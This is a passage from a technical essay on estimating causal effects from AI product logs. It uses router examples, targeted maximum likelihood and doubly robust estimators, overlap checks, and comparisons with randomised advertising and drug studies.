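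A log can record task type and length, but a user's taste, like that of Jin and Syrgkanis's reader of concise prose, is harder to record. Suppose one model writes short summaries and the other writes long ones. Half of all readers prefer each style, and each reader approves of 90% of summaries in the preferred style and 70% in the other. If 80% of readers choose the model that suits them, both models get 86% approval, though either would get only 80% if everyone had to use it. The comparison between the models happens to be right, but a company that retired one of them and expected 86% approval for the other would be six percentage points too high.

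The factors behind a router's choices are easier to find out, because its developers can log them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the GPT-5 router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limit, smaller versions of the models handled their requests. All of these factors can also affect the outcome, so an auditor needs them all in the log, including how close each user was to the limit. OpenAI also kept retraining the router on signals such as users switching models, so the auditor would need to know which version made each decision.

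OpenAI's Dots, always-on agents in ChatGPT, choose a model for each task and can use several on the same task (Sood, 2026, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*). When a task uses several models, "the request went to the large model" may not describe a single treatment.

A router trained on logs can perform much worse if its training ignores how requests were assigned to models. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) started with 44,241 prompts on which 13 models had all been scored. They created an artificial log by keeping only one model's score per prompt, favoring models that did well on that prompt, and trained new routers on that log. When price was ignored, a router that didn't correct for the assignment scored 66.9, routers that did scored between 83 and 85, and one trained on the complete data scored 86. However, the artificial log gave every model some chance of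 being assigned each prompt, which real routers often don't do.

### Variables to leave alone

Adjusting for the wrong variable can mislead, as with birthweight in the smoking example. Saddiki and Balzer's rule is that the adjustment variables must block every path by which a common cause could link treatment and outcome, and the treatment must not affect any of them. In a chat, adjusting for any turn after the model's first reply breaks this rule.

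The damage can be severe even in a perfect experiment. In this invented example, two models each get the same 1,000 requests, and users write a follow-up message whenever the first reply doesn't solve the problem.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 easy requests | 500 solved at once | 500 solved at once |
| 300 medium requests | 180 solved after a follow-up | 300 solved at once |
| 200 hard requests | 20 solved after a follow-up | 40 solved after a follow-up |
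| All requests | 70% solved | 84% solved |

The new model's solve rate is 14 percentage points higher overall. Both models solved every chat without a follow-up. Among chats with a follow-up, the old model solved 200 of 500 (40%) and the new model solved 40 of 200 (20%), because only the hard requests still needed a follow-up with the new model. An analyst who adjusted for follow-ups would conclude that the new model is 7 points worse.

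For a choice made at the start of a chat, W should include nothing after the user's first message. Documents that the system retrieves after choosing a model, and the output of tools that the model calls, are also part of the effect. If a user switches models halfway through, the earlier turns are effects of the first model, but they may also confound the second choice, because a bad reply may have caused the switch. For cases like this, Dang and colleagues recommend a longitudinal version of the adjustment formula, which handles each decision in order.

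The model can affect even the first message a user sends. Anthropic notes that users bring Claude the tasks they are more confident will work. If people know that a better model has arrived, they may attempt more difficult tasks. Adjusting for difficulty would then help estimate how well the new model handles a given request, but not how its release changed what users got done.

Anthropic's data on experienced users show how hard it can be to choose which variables to adjust for. Claude judged conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often when the user had signed up at least six months earlier. Comparing people within the same narrow kind of task reduced the difference to about 3 points, and also holding the model, type of use and country fixed brought it to about 4. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but also says that early adopters may be different and that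 dissatisfied users may have left. The adjustment could also have removed part of the effect. If experience helps partly by teaching people which model suits a task, holding the model fixed removes that benefit from the estimate.

### Too much detail

The request text may be the most useful part of an AI log because it often contains the confounders. Hospital records rarely include everything a doctor noticed, but if a router reads only the prompt, its choice can't depend on confounders outside it. An auditor with the full prompt therefore has a much better argument for exchangeability.

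But the same detail undermines positivity. Both models receive plenty of coding requests. They receive far fewer requests to fix a memory leak in a large C++ program, and a prompt quoted in full may appear only once. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analyses this conflict through the propensity score, the probability of receiving a particular alternative given the measured variables. Many flexible estimators need strict overlap, which means that every score lies between some fixed η > 0 and 1 − η, not just between 0 and 1. Otherwise a few records can dominate the estimate, because a request that reached the small model with only a 1% chance of doing so has to stand in for about a hundred similar requests.

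Strict overlap limits how well anyone can guess which model handled a request. The best possible guess is always the likelier model, and under strict overlap that guess is wrong at least a share η of the time. No classifier can therefore be right more than 1 − η of the time. D'Amour and colleagues use the same reasoning to work out how much of a dataset is usable:

share of requests with scores between η and 1 − η ≤ (1 − accuracy of the best classifier) ÷ η

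An auditor can check overlap before looking at any outcomes. If a classifier reads the prompts and correctly guesses which of two models handled the request 98% of the time on held-out requests, then at most about 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 20% of requests had between a 10% and a 90% chance of going to either model. A better classifier could only lower that ceiling. Low accuracy doesn't prove that overlap is good, since the classifier may have missed a pattern.

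D'Amour and colleagues also show that, as the number of measured features grows, strict overlap forces the average difference between the two groups' feature means towards zero, unless the features are strongly correlated. This is a demanding condition for a router, whose purpose is to treat different requests differently. But features of text are often correlated, so the result may be less restrictive for prompts than it sounds, and the classifier test is more informative.

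Auditors can improve overlap by describing requests less finely. If a router chooses a model using only a prompt's difficulty score and some randomness, the auditor can adjust for the score alone, and overlap in the score is enough. When users choose the model themselves, nobody knows which summary of the request is sufficient, and a coarse one may leave out a confounder. Auditors should also leave out variables that predict which model is used but have no other connection to the outcome, such as an app version that changed the default. Including them worsens overlap without removing any bias.

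### A router with no exceptions

Suppose the router had sent all 5,000 easy requests to the small model and all 5,000 hard ones to the large model. The log would show success rates of 90% and 60%, but neither difficulty level would have results from both models to compare. If W includes difficulty, exchangeability holds because nothing else influenced the assignment, but positivity fails for every request. If W omits difficulty, both models appear to have handled the same kind of request, and exchangeability fails instead.

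Statistical software may not warn the analyst that the small model never handled hard requests. Given a numerical difficulty score, a regression will extend the small model's trend on easy requests to the hard ones and report an estimate with a margin of error. Without that extrapolation, the average effect could be anything from −65 to +35 points, because the small model could have succeeded on anywhere from none to all of the hard requests, and the large model on anywhere from none to all of the easy ones.

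Most routers are less strict than this. GPT-5's usage limits, for example, sent some difficult requests to smaller models, which creates overlap as long as the log records who had reached the limit. Where overlap is partial, an auditor can narrow the population to requests that might have gone to either model. D'Amour and colleagues warn that this generally changes the estimand and, with very detailed data, may discard most of the sample. The result describes borderline requests, on which the models may differ less than on others.

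Another option is to estimate the effect only on requests that the large model received. This requires overlap in one direction, meaning that the small model must also have received requests like these. Suppose the router sends every easy request and one in ten hard requests to the small model. An auditor can't estimate how the large model would do on easy requests, because it never received any. But the small model handled requests similar to each one the large model handled, so the auditor can estimate how much the large model added on the requests it received.

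An auditor can also compare rules that the system could follow. If only the large model reads images, the system can't always use the small model, but it can use the small model for every request without images. The auditor can compare this rule with always using the large model. Requests with images go to the large model under both rules, so they don't contribute to any difference in outcomes between the rules.

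### Re-examining a published drug study

Auditors usually check other people's claims using data that other people collected. *Evaluating and improving real-world evidence with Targeted Learning* (Gruber, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) sets a precedent by applying the roadmap to a published study of ritodrine, a drug that doctors in Japan use to stop premature labour. In that study of 225 women pregnant with twins, Shinohara and colleagues found that each extra unit of total dose was associated with 2% higher odds of pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs. They warned that unmeasured health conditions ruled out a causal interpretation.

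The re-examination also found that the original regression assumed the log-odds of oedema changed in a straight line with the dose, whereas the unadjusted risk rose with doses up to about 50 units and then fell. The regression also adjusted for haemorrhage after birth and for whether the baby arrived at term. Gruber and colleagues learned from Shinohara that the study counted oedema from the start of follow-up until 24 hours after delivery, so for some women the birth and any haemorrhage came after the oedema.

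Gruber and colleagues found the decisive problem when they tried to write down a statistical estimand. Doctors gave ritodrine over time and could change the dose as a patient's condition changed, so the analysis has to adjust for her condition before each dose. The dataset didn't clearly record whether the condition or the dose came first. Doctors may also have slowed or stopped the infusion when they saw oedema, in which case the outcome affected the dose. Before estimating anything, the researchers concluded that they could not learn the effect of dose from these data.

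They then asked whether any ritodrine, compared with none, raises the risk. This avoids the problem of changing doses but runs into problems with positivity, because neither of the two women aged 16–20 and none of the three aged 46–50 had received the drug. Merging seven age groups into three gave each group at least 20 treated women, but it assumes that women within a wider group are comparable. In the router example, merging easy and hard requests would bring back the original error.

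Women with heart disease, diabetes and certain other conditions were a bigger problem, because doctors aren't supposed to give them ritodrine. The dataset didn't identify these women, so the researchers couldn't exclude them. Instead, they compared two rules, "treat unless the patient has such a condition" and "never treat". This comparison is relevant to whether the drug should stay on the market. They estimated that treatment raised the risk by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 33). They did not call this an unbiased estimate of the causal effect, because the unrecorded conditions could affect both treatment and risk. They also adjusted for magnesium and corticosteroid treatment as baseline variables, although a dataset with unclear timing may not show that these came before the ritodrine.

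An auditor of an AI system could do most of this with a list of the log's fields and an account of how requests reached each model. Suppose a vendor claims that customer-service staff get fewer complaints when they use its assistant more. If the log holds only monthly totals of use and complaints, it has the same defect as the ritodrine data, because staff may stop using the assistant after a complaint and the totals don't show which came first. The auditor can reject the claim as unsupported without seeing the totals, and can ask for the date and time of each use and each complaint.

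## Estimating the effect efficiently from a log

Once an auditor has a statistical estimand, they must estimate it from a finite number of records and say how precise the estimate is. In the router example this took one line of arithmetic, because the only confounder was whether a request was easy or hard. In a real log, hardly any two requests match in everything recorded about them, so the auditor has to fill the gaps with models, which will be somewhat wrong. Targeted learning offers ways to limit how much those errors affect the estimate.

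### Two ways to adjust

An outcome regression predicts success from the request and the model that handled it. The auditor uses it to predict how likely each request would have been to succeed with the large model and with the small one, then averages the differences, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

The other way is to weight each request using its propensity score g(W), the probability that a request with characteristics W went to the large model. In the example, g is 0.2 for easy requests and 0.8 for hard ones. Each of the 1,000 easy requests that the large model handled counts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times, and each of its 4,000 hard ones counts 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times, so together they represent all 10,000 requests. The large model's weighted success rate is (950 × 5 + 2,400 × 1.25) ÷ 10,000 = 77.5%. The same calculation gives 70% for the small model. Weighting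 doesn't require a model of success, but it does require g to be correct.

In outcome regression, a flexible machine learning algorithm can learn how success depends on the request, but it can predict very well and still give a bad estimate of the effect. Suppose an algorithm gets three of the four success rates right but puts the small model's rate on hard requests at 56% instead of 50%. This mistake is easy to make because hard requests handled by the small model are only a tenth of the log, and many algorithms pull estimates for rare cases towards the average. It raises the average squared prediction error by just 0.2%. But half of all requests are hard, so the small model's estimated average success rate rises from 70% to 73%, and the estimated effect falls from 7.5 points to 4.5.

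Coyle, Hejazi and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting Learning*, explain that machine learning optimises the fit to the data as a whole, but the auditor needs one particular summary of the data. Plugging the fit into the estimand leaves too much bias relative to the variance, and resampling the data (the bootstrap) doesn't give a valid confidence interval.

More data can make this problem worse because sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, while the errors of flexible algorithms typically shrink more slowly (Karim, 2026, *Three routes to one answer*). If the 3-point bias above shrinks with the fourth root of n, going from 10,000 requests to a million cuts it to about 1 point but cuts the standard error from about 1 point to 0.1. The bias therefore grows from about three standard errors to nearly ten.

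### How much each record moves the estimate

The repair starts from the efficient influence function, a formula for how much each record moves the estimand. For the average effect ψ it is

D = [A ÷ g(W)] × (Y − Q₁(W)) − [(1 − A) ÷ (1 − g(W))] × (Y − Q₀(W)) + Q₁(W) − Q₀(W) − ψ

As before, A is 1 if the large model handled the request and Y is 1 if it succeeded. Q₁ and Q₀ are the success rates that the outcome regression predicts for the large and small models.

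The last part, Q₁ − Q₀ − ψ, is the predicted effect on this kind of request minus the average effect. With correct predictions it is −2.5 points for easy requests and +2.5 for hard ones. The first two parts each contain a prediction error, Y − Q, which is the actual outcome minus the outcome the regression predicted. At most one of these two parts is non-zero for any request, because only one model handled it. The weight makes the error count for more when few similar requests went to that model.

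For a hard request on which the small model failed, the prediction was 0.5, so the surprise is −0.5. Multiplying by the weight of 5 and applying the minus sign in the formula gives +2.5, and adding 0.025 gives D = 2.525. Dividing D by 10,000 gives the record's contribution, which raises the estimated effect by about 0.025 percentage points. An easy request on which the small model succeeded has D = −0.15, about a seventeenth as large in magnitude.

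When g, Q₁, Q₀ and ψ are all correct, D averages zero, so if its average over the log is some distance from zero, the auditor can use that average to correct the estimate. The variance of D also limits precision. In large samples, no well-behaved estimator can have a variance below Var(D) ÷ n, where "well-behaved" means that a tiny change in how the data arose doesn't abruptly change the estimator's accuracy. An estimator that reaches this limit is called efficient.

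### TMLE from a wrong start

TMLE makes the correction by adjusting the outcome regression itself. It has five steps:

1. Fit the outcome regression.
2. Fit the propensity score, and keep it away from 0 and 1.
3. Update the outcome regression, using the propensity score, until the weighted surprises add up to zero.
4. Predict every request's outcome with each model from the updated regression, and average the difference.
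5. Compute the standard error from the influence values.

Practitioners of targeted learning usually use super learning for the first two steps. The analyst lists several candidate algorithms, and the procedure repeatedly trains each on part of the data and scores it on the rest. It then either keeps the best one or blends them, with weights based on those scores. Karim's list, for instance, includes a plain average, logistic regression, lasso (a regression that drops weak predictors) and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A varied list protects against relying on the wrong kind of model. With enough data, the version that keeps the best algorithm predicts about as well as the best one on the list. For prompts, the list should include an algorithm that can take text as input, since choosing the best candidate doesn't help much if they all predict poorly.

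To see what the third step does, start with a bad first fit. Suppose the outcome regression ignores difficulty and predicts 0.67 for every request with the large model and 0.82 with the small one. Averaging those predictions would give the misleading −15 points. The simplest version of the update, which Ross, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing targeted minimum loss/maximum likelihood estimators*, derive for a similar estimand, adds a multiple of the weight to each prediction:

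Q₁*(W) = Q₁(W) + ε₁ ÷ g(W)

Q₀*(W) = Q₀(W) + ε₀ ÷ (1 − g(W))

The coefficient ε₁ comes from regressing the large model's surprises on the weight 1 ÷ g(W), with no intercept. The numerator is the sum of the weighted surprises, 1,000 × 5 × 0.28 + 4,000 × 1.25 × (−0.07) = 1,050. The denominator is the sum of the squared weights, 1,000 × 25 + 4,000 × 1.5625 = 31,250. So ε₁ = 1,050 ÷ 31,250 = 0.0336. For the small model, ε₀ = −1,200 ÷ 31,250 = −0.0384.

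| | First fit | After the update | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, easy requests | 0.670 | 0.838 | 0.950 |
| Large model, hard requests | 0.670 | 0.712 | 0.600 |
| Large model, average | 0.670 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Small model, easy requests | 0.820 | 0.772 | 0.900 |
| Small model, hard requests | 0.820 | 0.628 | 0.500 |
| Small model, average | 0.820 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The estimated effect is now 0.775 − 0.700, or +7.5 points, which is correct. All four predictions in the updated fit are still wrong. For the large model, they are 0.112 too low on easy requests and 0.112 too high on hard ones, but these errors cancel in the average because each kind makes up half of the requests. The update is designed only to correct the average, so an auditor who read the effect on hard requests off this fit would get 8.4 points instead of 10. To estimate that effect, the auditor would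 have to make it the estimand and run a separate update.

In practice, analysts use a logistic version of the update, which Ross and colleagues recommend because it keeps predictions between 0 and 1. With the linear update, if some kind of request had only a 1% chance of reaching the large model, a coefficient of 0.0336 would add 3.36 to its predicted probability of success. In the router example, the logistic update gives the same two averages, 0.775 and 0.700.

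### Being wrong about one model

The estimate came out right despite the wrong initial outcome regression because the propensity score was right. Now suppose the outcome regression has all four success rates right, but the auditor wrongly thinks the router tossed a coin and sets g to 0.5 for every request. The surprises still average zero within each kind of request, whatever the weights, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again +7.5 points. The estimator is doubly robust, meaning it converges to the statistical estimand as the log grows if either model is right.

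If both g and the predictions are wrong, this protection no longer applies. With g at 0.5 and the predictions at 0.67 and 0.82, the weighted prediction errors already sum to zero, so the update changes nothing and the estimate stays at −15 points.

Karim gives the bias for the one-step estimator, a close relative of TMLE, as the average over requests of

[(ĝ − g) ÷ ĝ] × (Q̂₁ − Q₁) + [(ĝ − g) ÷ (1 − ĝ)] × (Q̂₀ − Q₀)

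where the hats mark the fitted models. Each term multiplies an error in one model by an error in the other. In the case where both are wrong, this comes to −22.5 points, exactly the distance from +7.5 to −15. If both models had only a tenth of those errors, plugging in the outcome regression would still miss by 2.25 points, but the corrected estimate would miss by about 0.4. This makes machine learning usable. Neither fit has to be exact, and if each one's error shrinks faster than the fourth root of n grows, the product shrinks faster than the sampling error.

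Double robustness protects an audit against mistakes in how one of the two statistical models uses the logged variables, but not against a confounder missing from the log, such as a user's taste in prose. It is most useful when a router assigns the AI models and records the probabilities it used, because the statistical model of assignment is then known to be correct. When users pick their own AI model, the auditor has to estimate both statistical models.

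### Precision, and users who come back

The fifth step is short. The standard error is the standard deviation of the influence values divided by √n. With a correct fit, the variance of D in the router example is

average of [Q₁(1 − Q₁) ÷ g + Q₀(1 − Q₀) ÷ (1 − g)] + variance of (Q₁ − Q₀) = 0.95

so the standard error is √(0.95 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.0098. The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from 5.6 to 9.4 points. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the 1,000 hard requests that went to the small model, since each has to represent five. Had a coin toss assigned the requests, about 6,600 would have been enough for the same precision. The wrong first fit costs little here. If the router's probabilities are known, it raises the standard error to about 0.0102.

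All of this treats the 10,000 requests as independent, which they aren't if the same people keep coming back. A demanding user's requests may all tend to fail, and a user with an unusual kind of task may be unusual every time. Suppose the log comes from 500 users with 20 requests each, and the influence values of two requests from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average then grows by a factor of

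1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The standard error rises to about 0.0166, and the interval widens to about 4.2 to 10.8 points. The log provides only as much information as about 3,400 independent requests. This reduction grows with the number of requests per user, so collecting another year of requests from the same 500 people would help much less than collecting them from new people.

The remedy is to add up each user's influence values and compute the variance from the users' totals. *The Causal Roadmap and Simulations to Improve the Rigor and Reproducibility* (Nance, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar approach in a trial of care for young people with HIV in Kenya and Uganda. The trial randomised whole clinics, so the analysis takes the standard error from clinic-level influence values. This method assumes that the units are independent of each other. If an AI product is sold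 to companies, colleagues may share prompts and habits, and the company is then a safer unit than the user. The method also needs identifiers for the units. LMSYS-Chat-1M has none for users, so nobody can correct its intervals in this way.

### One-step estimators and double machine learning

Two other well-known estimators use the same influence function as TMLE. The one-step estimator, also known as augmented inverse probability weighting, keeps the outcome regression unchanged and adds the average weighted surprise to the plug-in estimate. With the wrong initial regression above, the plug-in estimate is −15 points and the correction is (1,050 + 1,200) ÷ 10,000 = 22.5 points, which again gives +7.5.

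Double machine learning comes from econometrics, and Frauen and colleagues suggest it for language-model logs. Karim shows that, for the average effect, it is the one-step estimator with cross-fitting added. But the name also covers a different calculation. Frauen and colleagues describe double machine learning as predicting the outcome and the treatment, then estimating the effect from the residuals. In its simplest form, this calculation gives an average effect weighted by g × (1 − g), the same weighting that turned 7.5 points into 5.4 when the router split hard requests 98 to 2. An auditor who reads "double machine learning" in a vendor's report should ask which version the vendor used.

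Where overlap is good, the choice among these methods hardly matters. Karim applied six doubly robust estimators to data on 1,566 smokers, 403 of whom quit, to estimate how much weight quitting made them gain. The estimates ranged from 3.32 to 3.39 kg, with a margin of error of about 0.9 kg. Single runs of five software implementations ranged from 3.32 to 3.49 kg, roughly the spread one would expect from their settings and random data splits.

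How the analyst trains the models matters more. A flexible algorithm partly memorises the records it is trained on, so its prediction errors on those records are too small, and the correction depends on those errors. Karim found this in data on 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom received a heart catheter. The typical error was 0.30 on the training records and 0.42 on others, and the average correction was half as large as it should have been.

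Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the records into, say, five parts. For each part, the analyst fits both models on the other four and uses them only to predict the part left out. That way, neither model predicts records it was trained on. The theory assumes independent records, so in a log with repeat users, all of a user's requests belong in the same part. Otherwise, the models will make predictions for users whose other requests were in the training data.

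In *When Sample-Splitting Choices Matter in TMLE and AIPW*, Karim and Fu (2026) simulated 2,500 datasets of 3,000 patients with a known effect and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained that effect. With simple models and good overlap, the intervals from every method that used the full sample contained it 93 to 94% of the time. With a single random forest for both models and no cross-fitting, the rate fell to 38% for TMLE and 48% for the one-step estimator. Cross-fitting both models raised it to between 91% and 100%, but some of the intervals were then much too wide.

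The worst result, 12%, came from cross-fitting the outcome regression but not the propensity score, which is roughly what a widely used R package for TMLE does by default. The test was deliberately harsh because it used the forest alone, whereas super learning would normally combine it with simpler models. Still, a default that can fail this badly is a poor choice for an audit whose result nobody will check against the truth.

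### Small propensities

If the router had sent only 1% of hard requests, 50 in all, to the small model, each of those 50 would have to represent 100 hard requests. Even with a correct fit, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 14.5 points, and most of that uncertainty would come from those 50 records in a log of 10,000.

The usual response is to truncate, replacing any propensity below some bound with the bound. Karim uses 0.025, which caps the weights at 40. Truncation steadies the estimate but weakens the correction. The 50 requests would count as 2,000 instead of 5,000, so a one-step estimate would remove only 40% of whatever error the outcome regression makes about the small model on hard requests. Gruber and colleagues tried a bound that shrinks as the data grow, 5 ÷ (√n × ln n), which is about 0.005 for 10,000 records and 0.0004 for a million.

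The choice of bound can change the estimate. Karim and Fu re-estimated the effect of a 1970s American job-training scheme on employment, using a comparison group from a national survey that had very little in common with the trainees. Tightening the bound from 0.004 to 0.05 moved TMLE's estimate from 9.0 to 6.3 percentage points and cut the standard error by more than three quarters, which would make the second estimate look more reliable. The estimate also depended on the method. With the same list of algorithms and a bound of 0.025, three versions of TMLE gave about 7 to 8 points, while the one-step estimator gave 1, even though it shared its fitted models with one of the three.

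Researchers disagree about which of the two to trust in such cases. TMLE averages predicted probabilities, so its estimate always stays within the possible range, whereas the one-step estimate can fall outside it. Ross and colleagues credit this property with better performance in finite samples, and Coyle and colleagues prefer TMLE for the same reason. In Karim and Fu's simulations with small propensities, however, the one-step intervals contained the truth about 91% of the time and TMLE's between 66% and 81%. With a looser bound, the averages were 93% for the one-step estimator and 44% for TMLE. An estimate can therefore stay within the possible range and still be far from the truth. Karim and Fu tested only the form of TMLE described above, which puts the weight inside the update formula. Ross and colleagues also describe a form that uses it as a regression weight, which may be steadier.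 Until someone settles this for data like these, an auditor facing small propensities should report both estimates under several bounds and treat a large spread as a finding about the log.

Newer methods try to reduce the problem by simplifying the adjustment. In *Adaptive debiased machine learning using data-driven model selection techniques*, Lars van der Laan, Carone and colleagues (2026) study estimators that use the data to choose a simpler model that is good enough, for instance by dropping variables that predict the treatment but not the outcome. These estimators can beat the usual limit on precision by giving up some of the good behaviour that the limit assumes, but they rely on the selection step finding a simpler model that is close to true. They seem better suited to a secondary analysis than to an audit's main estimate.

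### Choosing the method before seeing the outcomes

By now the auditor has chosen the list of algorithms, the number of parts for cross-fitting, the bound, the estimator, the unit for the standard error, and the random seed that splits the data. Nance and colleagues warn of the temptation to try several versions and keep the one with the most favourable or most logical result. Each version looks reasonable on its own, and a vendor auditing its own product has an obvious reason to pick the most favourable one.

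They recommend choosing the method by simulation, with the real outcomes hidden. The analyst keeps the real records of who received which treatment and why, including their gaps and small propensities, but replaces the outcomes with simulated ones that have a known effect. The analyst then runs each candidate method on many such datasets, chooses one by criteria set beforehand, such as bias and how often the intervals contain the known effect, and writes it into the plan. In a randomised trial, a simpler check is to keep the outcomes and shuffle the treatments. Shuffling removes any effect, so a method that detects one in more than 5% of the shuffled datasets is unsafe.

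Williamson, Wyss and colleagues (2023) do this with messy records in *An Application of the Causal Roadmap in Two Safety Monitoring Case Studies*. They asked whether a class of common painkillers causes more acute kidney injury than opioids. Besides 91 variables that the investigators chose, they had 14,938 others from insurance claims and medical records that might serve as proxies for unmeasured factors. They compared eight propensity models in simulations that hid the real relation between drug and injury, picked the model that did best, and only then applied it to the real outcomes.

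This would suit an AI audit well. The vendor could hand over the log without the ratings or success labels, and the auditor could settle the method, test the code and publish the plan before asking for them. Karim and Fu's checklist of what to report covers most of what the plan should fix, including the bound, the share of records it affects, the software version and how the analyst chose the seed. Repeating the random split many times and taking the median makes it harder to pick a split that gives a favorable result. Nance and colleagues add that the simulations may show that no method can estimate the effect reliably, in which case the analyst has to change the question. The simulations can't reveal a hidden confounder, because the analyst invents the outcomes and would have to build the confounder in.

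### Whether a large log needs any of this

Efficient estimation can matter even with ten million conversations, because large logs often hold less information about an effect than their size suggests. A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 conversations appears about 100 times in ten million. Repeat users and small propensities reduce the effective sample size further.

Only 899 of the 21,343 patients in the kidney study had a kidney injury. Before adjustment, the painkillers appeared to raise the risk by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.0. After adjustment, the estimate was 0.5 points, with an interval of −2.7 to 3.8, more than five times as wide. The adjusted result is therefore compatible with both substantial harm and no harm.

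The better answer to the objection is about bias. Gruber and colleagues built 1,000 simulated datasets from the 19,408 complete records of the stroke trial. They invented a treatment that depended on patients' characteristics in a complicated way, set its true effect at −13.8 points, and removed about 5% of the outcomes.

| Method | Average bias, in points | Share of 95% intervals containing the truth |
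|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.2 | 0% |
| Matching on the propensity score, then regression | 1.4 | 48% |
| Weighting, with logistic regression | 0.5 | 86% |
| Weighting, with super learning | 0.2 | 93% |
| TMLE, with super learning | 0.1 | 95% |

The bias was half a point, which is small relative to an effect of nearly 14 but about as large as the standard error, so the intervals missed the true effect almost three times as often as they should have. With a hundred times as many records and the same bias, the intervals would be a tenth as wide and would nearly always miss it. The test favoured TMLE in one respect, because TMLE's developers designed the test and the data included every confounder.

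The objection is right about precision when a log holds millions of independent requests, with common outcomes and good overlap. Cutting the variance by a third then makes no practical difference. The auditor still needs to correct the bias that machine learning leaves in the estimate, and this correction matters more to the confidence interval as the log grows.

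## How adjusted estimates from logs compare with randomised experiments

An auditor can't calculate the causal gap from a log alone, but researchers can measure it where someone has run a randomised experiment. They set aside the randomised control group, estimate the effect from the remaining records as if there had been no experiment, and compare the result with the experimental estimate. If both estimates concern the same people and outcome, and the dataset is large, most of the difference is the causal gap.

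### Advertising on Facebook

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) compares adjusted estimates with randomised results for 663 advertising experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included about 7.3 million users. Facebook randomly assigned each user either to a control group that never saw the ad or to a test group that might see it. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad. Exposure within the test group was not purely random, because users had to visit Facebook during the campaign and the ad had to win an automatic auction that favours people Facebook expects to respond.

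For the experimental estimate, Gordon and colleagues compared the test and control groups and scaled up the difference to get the effect on people who saw the ad, much as Ni and colleagues did at Alibaba. For the adjusted estimate, they ignored the control group and compared test-group users who saw the ad with those who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, activity on Facebook, up to a month of earlier purchases or other outcomes, and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond. They adjusted in two ways, by matching on the propensity score and by double machine learning.

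The table gives the median lift, which is the increase in an outcome as a percentage of its rate without the ad.

| Outcome | Experiment | Propensity score matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

By these medians, double machine learning made the ads look three to five times as effective as they were. It came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in about four-fifths of cases, but still differed significantly from it in about three-quarters. The error also varied too much to correct by subtracting a fixed amount. For one group of early-step outcomes, where the experiments put the median lift at 127%, a quarter of the double machine learning estimates were below −27% and another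 quarter were above 930%.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook holds a new auction each time it can show someone an ad. These auctions use constantly changing information, most of which Facebook doesn't keep. Most of the features the researchers had dated from the Sunday before the campaign. Two users who looked identical that Sunday might spend very different amounts of time online over the next month, which would affect both whether they saw the ad and whether they bought anything.

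The estimates were more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, and more accurate when few people would have bought without the ad. Even in these cases, the errors were large. All three researchers worked for Facebook or its parent company, at least part-time, and had more detailed data than advertisers can usually get, and probably more than an outside auditor would have.

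### Links shared by friends

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) also used Facebook data, and its adjusted estimates came much closer to the experimental result. It estimates how much more likely people are to share a web link after seeing a friend share it. Friends have similar tastes, so many people would have shared the link anyway. In the experiment, Facebook hid friends' posts of particular links from a small random fraction of the users who would have seen them. Users shared 0.130% of the links they saw in friends' posts and 0.019% of the links in hidden posts, so seeing a friend's post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

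Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million cases in which a user hadn't been exposed to a friend's post of the link, and adjusted for different sets of variables.

| Variables adjusted for | How many times as likely | Share of bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 0% |
| Age and gender | 22.5 | 28% |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 39% |
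| Age, gender, activity and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 78% |
| Age, gender, activity and past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 91% |
| All of these | 7.4 | 97% |

The final estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. Most of the reduction in bias came from adjusting for one variable, the number of links from the same website that the user had shared in the previous six months. Hardly any users had shared links from websites that were unpopular before the study, and for those websites a similar, large bias remained whichever set of variables was used. An audit of a newly launched AI feature would face the same difficulty, because nobody has a history of using it.

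Gordon and colleagues also had records of earlier outcomes, so having the right kind of variable isn't enough. The size of the effects is part of the explanation. Eckles and Bakshy's full model estimated the rate of sharing without exposure at 0.0175%, about 9% below the experiment's 0.0192%. That error hardly matters when exposure multiplies sharing by seven. But for an ad with a true lift of 5%, the same error would produce an estimated lift of 15% (1.05 ÷ 0.91 = 1.15). Many claims about AI involve effects closer in size to the ad's. If a new model raises the success rate from 70% to 73%, the lift is only about 4%, so even an adjustment as good as Eckles and Bakshy's could leave an error twice the size of the effect.

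### Drug trials and insurance records

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which imitated 32 drug trials using three American insurance databases. For each trial, the team compared people starting one drug with people starting another, matched them on more than 100 characteristics from before treatment, and registered the protocol before comparing outcomes. The team chose trials that seemed possible to imitate, so the results are close to a best case for adjusted estimates.

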